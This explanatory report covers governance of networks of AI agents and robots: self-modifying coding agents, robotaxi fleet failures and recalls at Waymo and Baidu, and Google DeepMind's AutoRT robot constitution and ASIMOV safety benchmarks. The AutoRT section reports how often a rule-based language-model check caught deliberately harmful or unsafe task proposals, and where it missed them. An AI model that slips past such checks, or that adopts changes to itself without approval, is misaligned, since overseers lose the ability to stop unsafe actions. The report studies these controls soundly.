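# Governing networks of self-improving AI systems, sensors and robots

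## Networks of AI agents, sensors and robots, and three ways to govern them

A network of AI agents, sensors and robots is a group of programs and machines that exchange data and act partly on what the others report. Examples include driverless taxis that share a dispatch server and drones that share airspace. The members often have different makers and owners, and many keep changing after they enter service. Governing the network means deciding who sets its rules and who can enforce them. This is a familiar problem when one company has one product, but it is much harder when several companies each own a part and the parts keep changing.

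An agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning a step, taking it, observing the result and planning again. Definitions vary in scope. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Gradient Institute, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, uses the term for software that plans with a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Jordan, Day and Ingram, 2017) reprints an older, much wider definition that covers any physical or virtual entity that can act, perceive part of its surroundings and communicate.

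A physical agent is an agent that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) distinguishes such machines from the connected meters, cameras and thermostats of the "Internet of Things", which mostly sense and report. A camera that only reports is therefore a member of the network but not an agent. Its reports still matter a great deal, because a truck may move based on them.

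A small container port might have ten connected members. Three are cranes from one maker, four are driverless trucks from another, and two are cameras that belong to the landlord. The tenth is a software firm's scheduling agent, or orchestrator, which assigns jobs to the cranes and trucks and collects the results. Each of the four firms owns and runs what it supplied.

This network is heterogeneous, meaning that its members differ in kind, maker and owner. Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno (2026) note in *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* that connected devices vary in computing power, operating system and communication protocol. Lukas Esterle, who studies autonomous systems at Aarhus University, adds that designers cannot predict every future encounter, so a machine has to work alongside others its makers did not anticipate. Besides these technical difficulties, differences in ownership affect who controls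 the machines. A firm that buys cranes, trucks and cameras from three makers can still give orders to all of them, but if two identical trucks have different owners, there may be nobody in charge of both.

Much of the writing on governance uses the phrase "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead of "AI". The phrase comes from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. In December 2016 the IEEE Global Initiative released *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment with "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems" in its title. The initiative's glossary had the newer wording by October 2017. In an endnote to *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition, the initiative explained that "AI" was a vague term and that it wanted its principles to apply as broadly as possible, to care robots and driverless cars as well as to chatbots. Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach (2024), in *A Practical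 Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, prefer the phrase because an algorithm does nothing in the world until someone gives it data and an interface, and the word "system" includes those.

### Four ways a deployed system changes

The simplest kind of change is a developer update. The crane maker's engineers write new software, test it and send it to every crane through the network (an over-the-air update). A known firm wrote the new version and can, in principle, restore the old one. Such updates may come often, since AI models change within weeks while the machines that run them stay in use for years.

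Learning from fleet data works differently, because the new behaviour comes from the machines' own work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 robots on handling tasks. The robots shared a policy, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, which was first trained on human demonstrations and corrections. An operator marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searched the pooled successes for similar moments, and gave those moments extra weight in training. One robot's failure could therefore increase the weight given to another's success. The updated policy then went back to the fleet. On a multi-stage phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots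 that had contributed no training data.

Operators play only a small part in this. Someone who marks a phone as properly packed has judged one attempt, which is very different from judging the next policy. Robots on the same task may also run different versions of the policy during learning, so an inspector who has examined one robot cannot assume that another behaves the same way.

An agent can also change by accumulating memory or tools while its model stays the same. The port's scheduling agent might store a note that the second crane runs slowly on wet mornings and assign it fewer containers from then on, without any engineer releasing an update. Some agents even build new tools during a job, as Live-SWE-agent does when it repairs software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls Live-SWE-agent the first software agent to evolve continuously while it runs.

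Some programs rewrite their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that began with one simple coding agent and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version and kept it if it still ran and could still edit code. Scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers used test scores instead.

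The underlying language model stayed frozen throughout, and so did a hand-written step that turned test results into an instruction about what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too, so their program can revise how it produces its own revisions. The program improved at tasks beyond coding, including designing reward functions for robots (the scoring rules that robots learn from). The researchers kept the models, tasks and evaluation method fixed, and they do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

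A self-improving system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment because of what it or its fleet has experienced, whether or not a person approves each change. An ordinary developer update need not fit that definition, although it alters the machine all the same. What the four kinds of change have in common is a moment at which the new version takes over from the old one. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, have a notation that isolates this moment. They write an agent at round *t* as

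A*ₜ* = (S*ₜ*, H*ₜ*, θ*ₜ*)

where S stands for its memory, skills, tools and context, H for its architecture (the code and workflow around the model) and θ for the model's parameters. Experience yields a candidate, Ã*ₜ*₊₁. If someone or something accepts the candidate, it becomes A*ₜ*₊₁; otherwise the agent stays at A*ₜ*. The someone or something could be an engineer, a set of automatic tests or the agent itself, and the rule has the same form in each case. Choosing among them is a matter of governance.

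Zhou and colleagues order the components by depth. A change to the model's parameters can influence more decisions than a change to one stored memory, and it is harder to trace or reverse. An operator at the port can delete the note about wet mornings, but removing the effect of one bad week's driving from a retrained truck model is much more work. Adopting a change early makes use of fresh experience but relies on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows wider testing but delays the benefit. Their survey covers coding agents, where reversing a change usually undoes its effects, but restoring a truck's old software does not undo physical damage such as a knocked-over container.

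### Control and governance

Control is deciding what the machines do from moment to moment. Governance is setting, changing and enforcing the rules for that control. People often confuse the two, partly because engineers and lawyers both use words like "centralised".

Bezerra and colleagues describe two common designs. In one, small processors near the sensors do the first filtering, an intermediate layer combines their data and may direct several robots in a local network, and distant data centres do the heavy computation. In the other, each robot exchanges messages directly with its neighbours. Both descriptions cover where the computing happens but not who has authority over the result.

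Each of the port's trucks brakes on the readings of its own sensors, without a request to any server, so control over braking is entirely local. Yet the truck maker alone may hold the keys that install software on the trucks or disable them, in which case one company governs every braking decision in the fleet. Control can also be central while governance is shared, as when a single scheduling agent assigns all the jobs in the port but four firms each keep the right to withdraw their machines at short notice.

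Gradient Institute says that the safeguards available against a given risk depend entirely on how much governance the interacting agents share, not on their architecture. This rightly corrects the habit of inferring who has authority from a network diagram. Taken literally, though, it goes too far, because architecture limits what an authority can do with its powers. For example, a landlord with the right to halt a truck cannot halt it by radio if the link is down.

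Others besides owners and governments also have authority. Pöhler and colleagues count standards bodies, industry groups, research institutes and affected individuals among the actors in governance, and they include rules that guide behaviour but are not legally binding. At the port, an insurer that refuses to cover untested software may have more influence over updates than any regulator.

### Three regimes and five questions

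In a centralised regime, one body sets the rules for every member of the network and has access to all of them. The landlord might write into each lease that its control room has access to all ten members, whoever owns them.

In a federated regime, several bodies each govern their own members under shared rules and with shared infrastructure. The port's four firms keep their own machines but sign a common agreement and share one register of members, one format for traffic messages and one stop signal.

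In a distributed regime, no body has authority over the whole, and order comes from rules that each member applies to its neighbours. There is no port agreement. A truck gives way to any truck nearer to the crane, and a crane lowers its load only when its sensors detect a stationary truck underneath. (Gradient Institute's study also has three tiers, though it draws them for software agents and calls the last one "open environments".)

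The three ways of governing differ in who admits members, who authorises actions, who approves changes, who can observe and stop the system, and who answers for harm. A person or an organisation must answer for harm, because accountability, in the ordinary meaning that Jordan and colleagues record, includes an obligation to give a satisfactory answer to an outside overseer, and a crane cannot do that. The port might assign these roles as follows.

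| | Centralised | Federated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members? | The landlord, which issues a key to each machine | Each firm enters its own machines, if they pass a joint test | Nobody; any machine that follows the neighbour rules can take part |
| Who authorises actions? | The landlord, through its control room or through limits it sets for each machine | Each firm, within the shared traffic rules | Each machine's own program, from what it senses nearby |
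| Who approves changes? | The landlord, before installation | The firm that owns the machine, after notice to the others | Each owner alone, or no person at all |
| Who can observe and stop the system? | The landlord sees everything and has one stop command | Each firm watches its own machines; all must obey a shared stop signal | Each owner can stop only its own machines; nobody sees the whole |
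| Who answers for harm? | The landlord first, which may then claim from a maker | The firm whose machine broke the shared rules | Whichever owner an injured person can identify |

Suppose the truck maker sends an update that makes its trucks brake later and arrive under the crane two seconds sooner. The cranes' timing still depends on how the trucks used to drive. A landlord with full authority can test cranes and trucks together before allowing the update, if it has the staff and thinks to do so. Under the federated agreement, the truck maker must give notice and the crane maker can object, but only if the agreement lists braking among the changes that require notice. In the distributed port, the cranes' sensors register the earlier arrivals on the first morning. That may be enough if the rule about a stationary truck is a good one. If it isn't, no one can halt the whole port while the firms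 work out what happened. A regulator may also have its own test for whether the altered truck is still the machine it approved.

A real network can take its five answers from different columns. The truck maker might have to approve every change to its software centrally, while each truck settles right of way with its neighbours. The landlord might be able to stop machines that it has no say in admitting. Asking the questions one at a time reveals these mixtures, which a single label would hide.

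### Counting the links

A central server, or hub, is attractive partly because it can connect members with fewer links than joining every pair directly. A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each member can pair with *n* − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. The port's ten members make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but connecting each of them to a hub takes only ten links. An eleventh member would add ten possible pairs but only one link to the hub. With 100 members, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 100 links to the hub.

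Forty-five links is the maximum. Two cameras have little data to exchange, and a port with four links per machine would need only 10 × 4 / 2 = 20. A federated arrangement can need even fewer. If each of the four firms runs its own server and the servers all connect to one another, the port has ten links from members to servers and six between servers, 16 in all.

The hub, however, becomes a single point of failure. If it crashes, the trucks receive no new jobs, though each can still brake for an obstacle. An intruder who takes over the hub can reach all ten members. Peer-to-peer designs are more resilient, and Bezerra and colleagues note that they degrade gradually when the connection to outside infrastructure is intermittent. But each robot has to run its own models on its onboard computing power, and limited bandwidth restricts what it can learn from the others.

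Removing the hub does not stop machines from failing together either. Four trucks with the same braking software share its flaws whether or not a server connects them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many members of a network fail at once for a shared reason like this. Gradient Institute makes a similar point about software agents: those that run on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so they are poor at catching one another's mistakes. If the port switched off its central server and left the trucks to work out right of way themselves, all four would still get their software from the truck maker's update server. That server is also a hub, but it would not show up in a count of the messages between machines.

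## Robotaxi fleets run by one operator

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nearly all the powers over its fleet that the landlord would hold in a centralised port. It owns the cars, writes the driving software they share, sends out updates and runs the service that responds to the cars' requests for guidance on the road. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities in spring 2026. Each company has had a large number of its cars stop in city traffic, in incidents just over three months apart.

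### From the car to the regulator

The software in the car does the driving, but when it is unsure of something, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who may be several states away. The car continues to drive itself after the agent answers. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, describes one such exchange. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had been right to stop, and the human check reversed that. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed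 the same bus.

The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, which is accurate in that the person giving it does not steer the car. But if the car waits for advice and then follows it, that person has in practice authorised the action.

Waymo's own committees decide when to change the software. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or order an early software release. Its Safety Board decides whether a fault calls for a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

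States have their own powers over robotaxis, and Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, explains how California divides them between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and a company needs its approval before making certain changes, such as enlarging the service area. The Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service and must approve a passenger safety plan. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area and a new vehicle model for Waymo. The commission's staff approved the matching safety plan almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026, whereas a software release can reach the whole fleet in less than two weeks.

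### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from the days after the blackout, the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

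Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of the day in a filing to the utilities commission. It reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they crossed dark traffic signals without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or call them back. It resumed most of the service the next day.

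The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so most crossings evidently went well. Waymo also logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. These fit the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on, though sometimes only after an agent replied. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, at most 63 cars based on that percentage. Waymo knew of two that emergency crews had moved.

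It is unclear how much of the day's congestion these stops caused. Waymo pointed out that not all of them were related to dark signals, and that the total may include cars held up by other traffic. It described the volume of requests only as markedly above normal, so outsiders cannot work out how overloaded the agents were.

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily released the figure three weeks later but continued to claim confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. Waymo can observe its whole fleet, while the public sees only what the company releases or what turns up on video.

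### How the requests pile up

A group of remote agents can quickly fall behind. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, each reaches a dark signal every five minutes, and the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. Together the cars meet 160 dark signals a minute, so the agents fall behind if more than a quarter of those encounters lead to a request.

If 10% of these encounters prompt a request, the agents receive 16 a minute and have time to spare. If the share rises to 30%, they receive 48, which is eight more than they can handle. After an hour, 480 requests are waiting. In general, if *p* is the share of encounters that prompt a request, the backlog grows each minute by

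160*p* − 40

whenever that number is positive. The tipping point is *p* = 0.25. Below it there is no lasting queue, and above it the queue keeps growing. At 30%, it takes only ten minutes to build up 80 requests, at which point a new request waits two minutes and the car counts as a stoppage event under California's definition.

The figure of 480 is too high for a fixed fleet, because a car that is waiting at one signal does not reach the next. With *W* cars waiting, only 800 − *W* are moving, and at 30% they send 0.06 × (800 − *W*) requests a minute. That falls to 40 when *W* is about 133, so the queue would level off there. At any time, one car in six would be stopped at a junction with no working lights, each blocking a lane for a little over three minutes.

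Fleet growth can push such a system past its tipping point even if the cars themselves don't change. With 1,600 cars and the same agents, the tipping point drops from 25% to 12.5%. After the blackout, robotaxi experts Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Reuters, in an analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail, that they wanted additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, to ensure that operators can deal with large-scale failures. Cummings also called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for a catastrophic failure. Koopman worried about an earthquake, which could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights.

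The operator can add agents, take cars off the road or have the cars send fewer requests. Waymo took cars off the road that evening and later made two changes to how it handles requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. Both are sensible repairs made centrally. However, marking a region means that cars there cross more junctions on the software's judgement alone, and if the software is wrong about some kind of junction, every car will make the same mistake.

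Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address. In May 2026, the commission's staff did ask the company how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and approved its expansion after it described its incident teams and its communication with riders. San Diego's public transport agency had protested against the expansion because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. Huneycutt explains that the staff ruled this was not a valid ground for protest, because the DMV is responsible for road safety and local control belongs in a separate proceeding.

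### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Local police said a systems fault was the likely cause, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) similarly reports that the local authorities' first inquiries pointed to a "system error". Neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

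凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the technology pages of the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives a more specific explanation. It reports, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimum-risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, whereas EFE reports no accidents or injuries. A lost connection is plausible, since a hundred cars are unlikely to break down on the same evening without a shared cause, but a faulty server or a bad update would fit the public facts just as well.

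If the Chinese account is right, the cars may have done what their designers intended. An automated vehicle that can no longer drive safely performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping. Stopping in its lane may be reasonable for one car with a dead connection, since other drivers can go round it. When a hundred cars do so at once on the ring roads of a large city, they create a new danger and make it harder for help to get through. A risk assessment for a single car would not have revealed either problem. 凤凰网科技 describes a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Neither the car's SOS button nor the phone in its rear screen brought effective help, and traffic police eventually got the passenger out.

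The authorities reacted both locally and nationally. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether, and three national agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out a safety review. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the government also suspended new permits in April, which prevented robotaxi companies from adding cars, starting new test projects or entering other cities. Companies could keep running the cars they already had, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide reported normal service elsewhere.

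The freeze therefore limited the whole industry's growth because of one company's failure. This was hard on Baidu's rivals, but there was a case for it while nobody outside Baidu knew whether other companies' cars would behave the same way. Bloomberg reported on 23 July that the review had ended in late June and that permits were gradually returning in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's return was less clear. Since early July, Wuhan residents had posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the road, some with safety drivers, but on 9 July 凤凰网科技 still described most of the cars as parked under covers in remote car parks. The cause had not been published, so outsiders could not judge whether it had been fixed.

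Meanwhile, a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems was moving towards approval, its text having been finished on 16 June. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, a car's onboard system must carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not leave the problem to remote staff. Such a rule would apply to both the San Francisco failure and the suspected one in Wuhan, because a car that got no reply from remote staff would have to resolve the situation itself.

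The standard's effect depends largely on how inspectors interpret "reasonable". A car that stops in the fast lane has also acted without remote help. If inspectors accept that as a reasonable strategy, a fleet could comply with the standard and still repeat the Wuhan stoppage. If they expect the car to leave the flow of traffic before stopping, the manufacturer has to give it enough computing power and map data to do so without a connection.

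### Recalls that arrive after the repair

Waymo updated its whole fleet to deal with San Francisco's dark signals, and it has done the same for faults in the driving itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep, and the car slowed but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and new maps to bar all 3,791 of its driverless cars from operating at times and in places with a high risk of flooded fast roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall.

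Waymo was the only owner to notify in this recall, and its cars already had the interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development. It told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report and to file eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones.

Despite the interim limits, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta later in May, and the company paused its service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee (Dallas Observer, *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, 2026). Waymo had thought it could fix the software without interrupting service.

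In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive past the flashing lights to clear the road. The feature for making way was older, but it had not caused this behaviour before the release.

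Waymo sent that release to most of its fleet in mid-September. The first known violation was on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December. By the time NHTSA received the report, all 3,067 cars had been running the fix for more than three weeks.

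Violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked the company to keep its cars away while children got on and off buses, and said Waymo refused. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that, according to the agency, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March.

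Both statements can be true, because a fix can remove one cause and leave others in place. No change to the prediction software, for example, would have stopped the agent in Michigan from answering "No" in January 2026. That is a single case, and NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the rest. A recall gave the agency a record of the repair and a basis for asking about it a year later, but not a test of the new software before the cars drove with it.

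### One repair for every car, one fault in every car

Waymo issued a third recall because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The software had either given too much weight to avoiding other hazards or not recognised the roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

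| Fault | Cars in the recall | First known event | All cars changed by | Recall decided | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 | Further violations; federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (limits on operation only) | 24 April 2026 | Two cars stopped in floodwater in May 2026 |
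| Entering freeway roadworks | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Three cars entered roadworks on 5 November 2026 |

The operator applied the flood limits impressively quickly. A taxi company with 3,791 human drivers could message them all about flooded roads on the same day, but it could not make them all obey. Finding and repairing a software fault took longer, 56 days in the school-bus case and 79 in the roadworks case, counted from the first known event to the last updated car. In all three cases, something similar happened again after the whole fleet had the remedy, so the value of fast delivery depends on how well the fix works.

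The same delivery system that makes quick repair possible also spreads faults. All three recall reports put the share of cars with the defect at 100%. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at roadworks on one day, unless the cones were badly placed, but seven copies of one program may well do so. Multiple failures with one shared source are called common-cause failures.

Waymo answers its critics mainly by citing its overall safety record. It told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. That is the company's own figure, and even if it is right, an average over many miles is little help in judging how failures cluster. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still stop in a hundred places at once.

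Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose a new version contains a fault that appears once in 10,000 trips, and each car makes 20 trips a day. In a trial group of 100 cars, the fault will appear about once every five days. In a fleet of 3,000, it will appear six times a day. The trial reduces the harm, but it also produces fewer warnings, and somebody has to recognise the one that appears. Waymo's August release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first violation that the company later traced to it happened after that point. When an update is a repair, a slower release leaves the old fault in the waiting cars for longer.

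A permit gives the regulator a stronger position than a recall. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its driverless cars from all freeways in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work and the department has reviewed them. In a recall, by contrast, the company repairs the fault and reports what it did, and the cars can keep driving while the agency asks questions.

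The California DMV's authority ends at the state line. But Waymo also operates the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it stopped its commercial freeway rides there on the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

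## Robots directed by language models that collect their own training data

In January 2024, Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory that shares a parent company with Waymo, published a system in which a language model helped choose what robots did and what their software learned next. In a robotaxi fleet, passengers make the first choice and engineers make the second. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that roamed office buildings looking for things to do. A language model proposed tasks based on what was in view, a written list of rules excluded unsuitable ones, and the recordings became training data.

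The aim was to relieve a shortage of recordings of robots at work. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but making good robot recordings usually takes one person for every robot.

### How AutoRT found its tasks

Each robot had a single arm on a wheeled base and a camera on its head. It drove to a place where a shared map of the building showed objects. A vision-language model, which turns images into text, then described the scene and named five objects in it. A language model received this description and the rules, then proposed a list of tasks.

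A language model then checked the list. For each task, it had to either give a reason to reject it or name a way to carry it out. A person could steer the arm remotely, a hand-written script could pick up an object, or the robot could use RT-2, an early vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a policy that follows written instructions. The software chose an accepted task at random, the robot attempted it, and a program scored the recording by how much it differed from earlier ones.

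Ahn and colleagues called their rules a "robot constitution". It opens with a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: a robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself, and must obey orders. The researchers removed Asimov's clause about harm through inaction. They ranked self-protection above obedience because their robots needed protection from people's requests more than people needed protection from the robots. Further rules excluded tasks that involved living things, sharp or electrical objects, or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that required two arms. The last line was reserved for a human command, such as an instruction to collect gardening tasks.

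Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts to carry out more than 6,650 different instructions. At the busiest times, more than 20 robots worked at once. One person supervised three to five robots, or up to eight if they were stationary. The simple script made about 95% of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. People steering the arm succeeded in 82% of their attempts, and RT-2 succeeded in 4.7%.

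People influenced the data more than the robots' apparent independence suggests. Engineers set how often each method ran, mostly based on how many supervisors were available. Staff scattered toys, drinks cans and other objects around some rooms and swapped them daily. In a small trial, the robot announced its diversity score aloud after each attempt, and the supervisor rearranged the room to raise the score, leaving tables crooked and recycling bins overturned.

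AutoRT was also not self-improving, because it kept data collection separate from the improvement of the policy. The fleet did not get better at its work as the recordings accumulated. To check that the new data was useful, the researchers used it to retrain RT-1, an older policy. The gains were small and came from small samples. Successes rose from none to three in 24 attempts at picking up objects from different heights, and from one to three in ten attempts at wiping.

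AutoRT is a centralised regime because Google DeepMind decided which robots could join, wrote their rules and supplied the staff who could stop them. Its novelty was using a language model, given a page of rules, to authorise most of the individual tasks.

### What the constitution caught

Ahn and colleagues examined 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible for the robot. The check rejected 17 of those 31 (55%) and 28 of the 228 suitable tasks. Suitable tasks made up 88% of the list before the check and 93% after it.

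All 14 of the missed tasks were meant for a human operator, who refused them, so no unsuitable task in this sample reached a robot working by itself. But 31 unsuitable tasks are too few to establish how often this would happen, and the researchers concluded that some human supervision remained necessary.

They also built five deliberately difficult scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They varied the instructions to the model that proposed tasks, in one case prompting it for harmful ideas. They ran the check with and without the constitution. The table gives the share of tasks remaining after the check that were safe and feasible.

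| Instructions for proposing tasks | No check | Check without the constitution | Check with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose harmful tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| Propose tasks, with no rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| Propose tasks that obey the constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

The written constitution mattered, since a check without it achieved almost nothing. Ahn and colleagues write that it worked best when used both to propose tasks and to check them. The highest figure in the table comes from harmful proposals followed by a constitutional check, but only 15 tasks remained after that combination, compared with 30 when both steps used the constitution. The benefit of using it in both steps was that more good tasks were left.

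The check caught 94% of the bad tasks when the proposals were openly harmful, but only 67% when the proposing model had already followed the constitution. The bad tasks that remained were probably less obvious, and the check was not independent, because a similar model applied the same rules. Both steps also relied on the same written description of the scene, so if the vision model overlooked a knife, neither step could apply the rule about knives.

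### Testing judgement about physical danger

Google DeepMind has since developed a series of safety tests named ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first of them. It also proposed having a model draft the rules from examples of undesirable situations, rather than having people write them by hand. An automatic procedure then amends the rules, usually making them more general. The result may be better than a single page of rules inspired by science fiction. But a constitution that a program can amend is another part of the robot that changes, and somebody has to approve each new version.

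Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They used AI models to turn reports of real injuries from American hospital emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

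The best models of September 2025 identified the type of danger in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were much worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 did 27% worse on video than on text, and GPT-5 did 40% worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment a robot could prevent an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. The smaller, faster models that could run on board a robot generally did worse than the large ones.

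Another 164 images tested whether a model respects the physical limits of a particular robot. For instance, a model might be told that each of its arms can carry 10 kg and then asked to point to the objects it may lift. Every image contained at least one object that broke the stated limit, and depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers pointed to such an object. Errors were most frequent when the limit concerned the shape and type of the gripper. A model given a rule like AutoRT's ban on lifting anything heavier than a book could therefore still break it by misjudging the object. Jindal and colleagues found that more computation before answering reduced the errors, as did training on worked examples of such reasoning.

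On 30 July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA that controls whole humanoid robots and a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to direct it. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts which tasks are possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

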